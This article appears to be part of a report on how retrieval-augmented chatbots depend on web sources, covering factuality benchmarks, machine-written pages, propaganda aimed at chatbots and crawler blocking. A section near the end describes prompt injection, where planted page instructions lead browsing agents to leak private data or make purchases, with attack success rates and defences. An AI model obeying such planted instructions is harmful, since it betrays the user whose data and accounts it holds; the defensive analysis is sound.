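|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 22.2 | 83.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 31.0 | 77.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5 | 55.5 | 73.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 16.4 | 67.9 | 9.6 |

All 15 models on the leaderboard gave fewer wrong answers on the search test than on the memory test. Search also narrowed the range of scores, from about 16–76% on the memory test to 60–84% on the search test. GPT-5 mini scored very low on the memory test, but with search it came within ten points of GPT-5.

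The two tests use different questions, so the table does not show how much search improves accuracy. The memory test includes only questions that five open models had got wrong, and the search test includes only questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could not answer without searching. In the developers' tests of older Gemini models on one group of two-step questions, accuracy was 30% without search and 38% with it, a much smaller gain than the table might suggest.

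Other tests on identical questions show larger gains. Retrieval raised Llama 3.1's score on SimpleQA from 1.5% to 74.0% in experiments by Fang's group, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 54.1% to 76.2% in *DeclineCraft*. Retrieval clearly reduces factual errors on questions like these. The gain is largest when the model can answer few questions without retrieval and one good passage contains the answer.

FACTS also tests faithfulness by having a model write a long answer from a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 74.2%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, although it did far better than 2.5 Pro on memory and search, so finding facts and sticking to a document are evidently different skills. The scoring is strict, because one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. An answer with 20 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being supported, would pass only 67% of the time.

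Progress on the search test has been modest since then. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on both tests, with 78.9% from memory and 85.6% with search, which means it did not correctly answer about one search question in seven.

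## What happens when the sources are poor, manipulated or closed?

Suppose someone publishes a web page today that wrongly says the village bridge opened in 1880. A chatbot that finds the page can repeat the error this afternoon and cite the page accurately.

False pages get into training data too, but they have no effect until a developer collects them and trains a new model, and their effect is then hard to remove. Models also rarely learn a fact that only a few pages mention. In a retrieval system that reads five passages, one false page can be a fifth of the model's evidence. But the citation shows where the error came from, and the operator can delete the page from the index without retraining the model.

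Companies can correct some failures quickly. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Bing search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the failed searches NPR had shared with the company. But a claim can still reach users after its source is removed. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting a Russian propaganda network's websites in March 2025, then began citing the network's posts on the social platform VK.

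### Machine-written pages in search results

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the largest estimate of how much of the web is machine-written. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for known errors in their two detectors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, and the share was growing by about 8 percentage points a year.

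Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center got a much lower figure for July 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The researchers used a single detector and did not correct for the text it misses, which probably explains part of the difference. The focus on English pages can't explain the lower figure, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others.

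The machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% for more than a year, according to an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite described in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The share of the whole web can still rise, because each month's new pages contain a higher proportion of AI text than existing pages.

The effect of these pages on retrieval depends on how many reach search results and answers. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025 and classified 18,169 of the sites it returned, using 15 pages from each. Of these sites, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and 43.8% of the searches had at least one such site in the top ten results. Bing ranked the machine-written sites only slightly lower than the rest, at a median position of 12 compared with 11. The true shares are probably higher, because the detector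 misses text from newer models.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, checked what chatbots cite. They asked four of them 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. About 16% of the cited pages they could read were machine-written, with large differences between products:

- 27.8% for Copilot
- 14.7% for Gemini
- 9.4% for Perplexity
- 7.3% for ChatGPT

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, found a far higher share for ChatGPT. They classed 42.7% of its references as machine-written in June 2026, up from 38.9% in January. They work for Graphite, and most of their questions asked for comparisons of products, businesses or places, where companies can profit from a recommendation. On their other questions the share was 27.5%. They also used a different detector and counted pages that were only partly machine-written.

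Machine-written news articles seem more likely to contain errors, though a machine-written page can be accurate. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) covers 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025, of which a detector flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain hallucinated claims.

### What happens to retrieval as they spread

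In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated a web filling up with this material. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten pages from Google. They then had a small language model write 20 more in the style of a content farm, each combining several of the originals, and added these to the originals one at a time. The table compares keyword search with a language model that ranks the pages.

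| Machine-written share of all pages (%) | Share of top ten, keyword search (%) | Share of top ten, model ranker (%) | Correct answers, keyword search (%) | Correct answers, model ranker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.2 | 68.4 |
| 33 | 42.9 | 45.1 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| 50 | 68.1 | 76.0 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
| 67 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 67.7 | 70.2 |

Machine-written pages were overrepresented in the top results, but the answers got no worse. A judging model rated 66.8% of the machine-written pages correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals, perhaps because combining several pages filled gaps in each. The results did become less varied. Ten results that look like separate sources may all be rewrites of the same few pages, so a mistake in those pages could appear in most of the results. The experiment did not test a feedback loop, because every machine-written page drew only on original pages.

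Druck and Smith tested that loop. In one version, a model answered a question ten times from a set of web pages. The researchers had the model expand one of the answers into an article, replaced one of the pages with it, and repeated the process. When the question was about the best streamers on the video site Twitch, the streamers named at first varied across the ten answers. After five rounds, each streamer appeared in all ten answers or in none. One who had appeared in half of the answers was now in all ten, while another who had come up often was gone.

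The researchers ran 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 79.6% ended with essentially identical answers. In the most realistic version, new articles joined a growing pool and had to compete in a search. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Chat, the share of comparison questions on which all ten answers named the same items rose from 2% to 77%. In the swapping version, a single replacement was enough to collapse 22.8% of comparison questions, close to the 28.7% that collapsed when the researchers replaced every page at once. The models cited their own articles more than the number of those articles justified, even when the researchers controlled for quality.

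The real web should change more slowly than the simulated one, because every new article in the simulations answered exactly the question under test and nobody else published anything in the meantime. The loss of variety in answers matters most for questions with no single right answer, such as who the best streamer is. If users ask what year a bridge opened, they want the same answer every time, provided the year is right.

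### Pages written to influence answers

Some publishers write pages for chatbots to pick up. Much of this is ordinary marketing. For example, Allaham and Diakopoulos mention companies that publish AI-generated "best of" lists that rank their own brand first.

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the network's aim as influencing chatbots rather than persuading readers directly. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, cites an estimate that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The model's developers removed the network's domains from their training data.

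NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on the Pravda network's false claims in March 2025 and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, could not reproduce a rate close to that. Working from Britain and Switzerland, they gave four chatbots 13 prompts several times each and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and Gemini gave about two-thirds of those. Pravda sites were cited in 8% of the answers, usually while casting doubt on the claim, and only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

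This was not an exact replication. NewsGuard had not published all its prompts, so Alyukov's group used five of them and added eight others. They also tested fewer chatbots, about a month later. But they pointed out that the original figure might be too high, because NewsGuard seems to have counted some answers that mentioned a false claim in order to debunk it.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from very specific prompts that matched a Pravda story and little else. On this view, the chatbots cited propaganda because the search returned nothing better, and flooding the web with millions of articles had little effect.

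However, the two explanations are compatible. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) refers to earlier findings that hostile states may target data voids deliberately. A propagandist can invent a minor story that the BBC never covers instead of trying to outrank the BBC on a major one, and being the only source then matters more than the volume of articles.

Later audits also disagree. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time in January 2026. It also reported that Anthropic's Claude had got worse since May 2025, when it gave false information on only 3 of 45 prompts about Pravda claims. NPR's results in August were more favourable to chatbots. The AI summaries in search engines did worse than the chatbots, and failed to challenge false claims more often than ordinary search results did.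 Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

Auditors choose questions likely to produce bad answers, so these percentages don't measure how often everyday answers contain propaganda. They are better evidence of which products and subjects are weak.

### Text that a model treats as an instruction

A page can also affect a system through instructions, even if it makes no claims about the world. A language model receives the user's request and the retrieved text as one sequence of tokens, so it may follow an instruction in the page as if the user had written it. This is called prompt injection. Anthropic points out that every web page, advertisement, embedded document and script that a browsing agent loads could contain such instructions.

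The harm depends on what the system can do. If it can only answer questions, it might give a biased answer. An agent with access to someone's email and payment details could send private information to a stranger or buy something.

Developers now publish failure rates for attacks that use manipulated sources, and these rates have fallen considerably. Willison (2025) noted on his blog that in August 2025, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent without safeguards succeeded in 23.6% of 123 test cases. For the later Claude Opus 5, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's report on the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

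A system that blocks every attack in 129 scenarios could still have a true attack success rate as high as about 2.3% (3 ÷ 129, the usual 95% limit when no attack succeeds), even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks. Real attackers also adapt to the defences and can keep trying.

An earlier system card, from February 2026, shows how much repeated attempts can help an attacker. For an agent that operated a computer through its graphical interface, VentureBeat reports that attacks without safeguards in place had a success rate of 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 25 attempts would have made success almost certain. Every attack therefore failed in some scenarios, while in others one eventually succeeded.

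PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes an attack success rate of 1% as a meaningful risk. At that rate, a service whose agents encountered 10,000 hostile pages a day would face 100 successful attacks daily.

Developers combine several defences because none is complete. They train models to ignore instructions planted in web pages, scan incoming pages for them, and limit what an agent can do without asking the user. Microsoft also uses a technique called spotlighting to separate untrusted text from the user's instructions. Microsoft's FIDES system uses information flow control, in which software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks certain actions when untrusted data could affect them. This protection works even if the model follows the planted instructions, but it can also block useful actions on harmless pages.

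### When good sources close

Retrieval systems also depend on what publishers let them read. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Most of its figures come from the sites' robots.txt files.

| | Reputable news | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse at least one AI crawler, September 2023 | 23% | 4.6% |
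| Refuse at least one AI crawler, 2025 | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named | 15.5 | 0.8 |
| Refuse ChatGPT-User, May 2025 | 45.3% | under 5% |
| Server blocks requests in ClaudeBot's name | 24.8% | 25.6% |

The figures for ChatGPT-User matter most here because it is a retrieval crawler. Nearly half of the reputable sites asked it not to crawl them, compared with almost none of the misinformation sites.

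The last row shows that when the researchers sent requests in ClaudeBot's name, the servers of both groups refused about equally often. The gap is therefore mainly in what sites ask of crawlers in robots.txt, and it affects a company only as far as the company complies. A chatbot that follows robots.txt could end up with weaker sources than one that ignores it. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not check which pages crawlers collected, so the study doesn't show how much worse the open index has become.

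Lost income could reduce the supply of good pages even if no site blocks access. Suppose a newspaper spends £200 on an article about the history of a local bridge and earns 2p in advertising per visit. With 15,000 visits it makes £300, a profit of £100. If chatbots answer half of those readers' questions directly, income falls to £150 and the article loses money. If the newspaper stops publishing such articles, chatbots have fewer sources for later questions. These numbers are invented, but visits have fallen, and even publishers with AI licensing deals have seen click-through rates drop sharply. It is much harder to measure how many articles go unwritten as a result.

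Paid access could reverse this. In the example, the newspaper would break even if chatbots paid it £50, or about two-thirds of a penny for each of the 7,500 answers that replaced a visit. Licences could also give retrieval systems paywalled articles, which are edited by people and missing from the open web. A company that pays for each use has a reason to choose sources carefully.

Whether payment improves quality depends on what it rewards. A flat fee per use goes to the cheapest producer of usable pages as readily as to a reporter. He and Govindan found 18 machine-written sites that shared one advertising account and had published over 290,000 posts between them, and such a fee would benefit a business like that. A small local history site, meanwhile, is unlikely to negotiate a licence. Alyukov and colleagues suggest a more targeted use of money, with search companies working with news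 organisations to fill data voids before propagandists do.

### Choosing better sources

The simplest defence is to rank sources by reputation, often measured by how many well-connected sites link to a page's domain. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the most central group of domains and 27.5% in the least central. Pew's figures for .edu and .gov addresses were around 1%.

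Ranking by reputation makes obscure facts much harder to find. The two least central groups in the Visokay study contain small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, and they account for 70.5% of all the pages. The history page that gives the bridge's opening year is probably among them. A new owner can also inherit a site's reputation without having earned it. About two-thirds of the machine-written sites in He and Govindan's search results had an archived page from before 2023, and some had taken over abandoned addresses. The former address of a nonprofit for the study of government later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

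Using a model to rank pages by their content can filter out some bad ones. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues added pages in which a model had replaced correct facts with plausible false ones. When these made up two-thirds of the collection, they took 19% of the top ten places in keyword search but less than 0.1% with the model ranker. The model that wrote the answers almost never cited them, and accuracy with keyword search fell only from 68.2% to 65.6%. However, these pages began as clickbait, so the ranker may have placed them low more for their style than for their errors, and carefully written false pages would be a harder test.

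Filtering out all machine-written text is less promising. The detector that He and Govindan built worked well in 2025 but identified none of the 67 sites they generated with a commercial website builder in September 2026. A commercial detector caught them, but checking 100,000 sites with it would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 with their own detector. A filter on machine-written text would also remove accurate pages and keep false ones that people wrote.

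Provenance records state who published a text, when, and what it draws on. Voluntary disclosure is currently too rare to rely on. Allaham and Diakopoulos looked for a statement about AI use on 200 of the cited pages that their detector had flagged, and found none. Digitally signed records would let honest publishers prove where a page came from, but a missing record means little while most good pages also lack one.

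With a curated datastore, the operator decides in advance which sources the system can search. This excludes most propaganda and makes hidden instructions less likely. A curated datastore suits a hospital or a law firm better than a general chatbot, which has to answer questions about the day's news and about places the curators have never heard of.

A system that searches the open web can instead look for agreement among sources. Suppose a typical page gives the bridge's correct opening year four times out of five and otherwise gives the other candidate, and that 1874 and 1880 seem equally likely at first. Each independent page then multiplies the odds in favour of its year by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If three pages say 1880 and one says 1874, the odds are

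4³ / 4 = 16 to 1 in favour of 1880

But if two of the three pages copied the third, they add no evidence. The odds are then 4 / 4 = 1, and the two years are equally likely. A system that just counts pages would be about 94% confident in a year that has an even chance of being wrong, and with 150 copies it would be practically certain.

Lawfare describes how a propaganda story spreads through fringe outlets until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce it. Software can recognise word-for-word copies, but a language model can reword an article in seconds. Shared advertising accounts, identical site code and publication dates are harder to disguise, and He and Govindan used the first two to link sites that otherwise looked unrelated. Tracing each claim to its origin is more reliable. Three websites that took a bridge's date from the same blog count as one source, while a council record and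 a newspaper from 1874 count as two.
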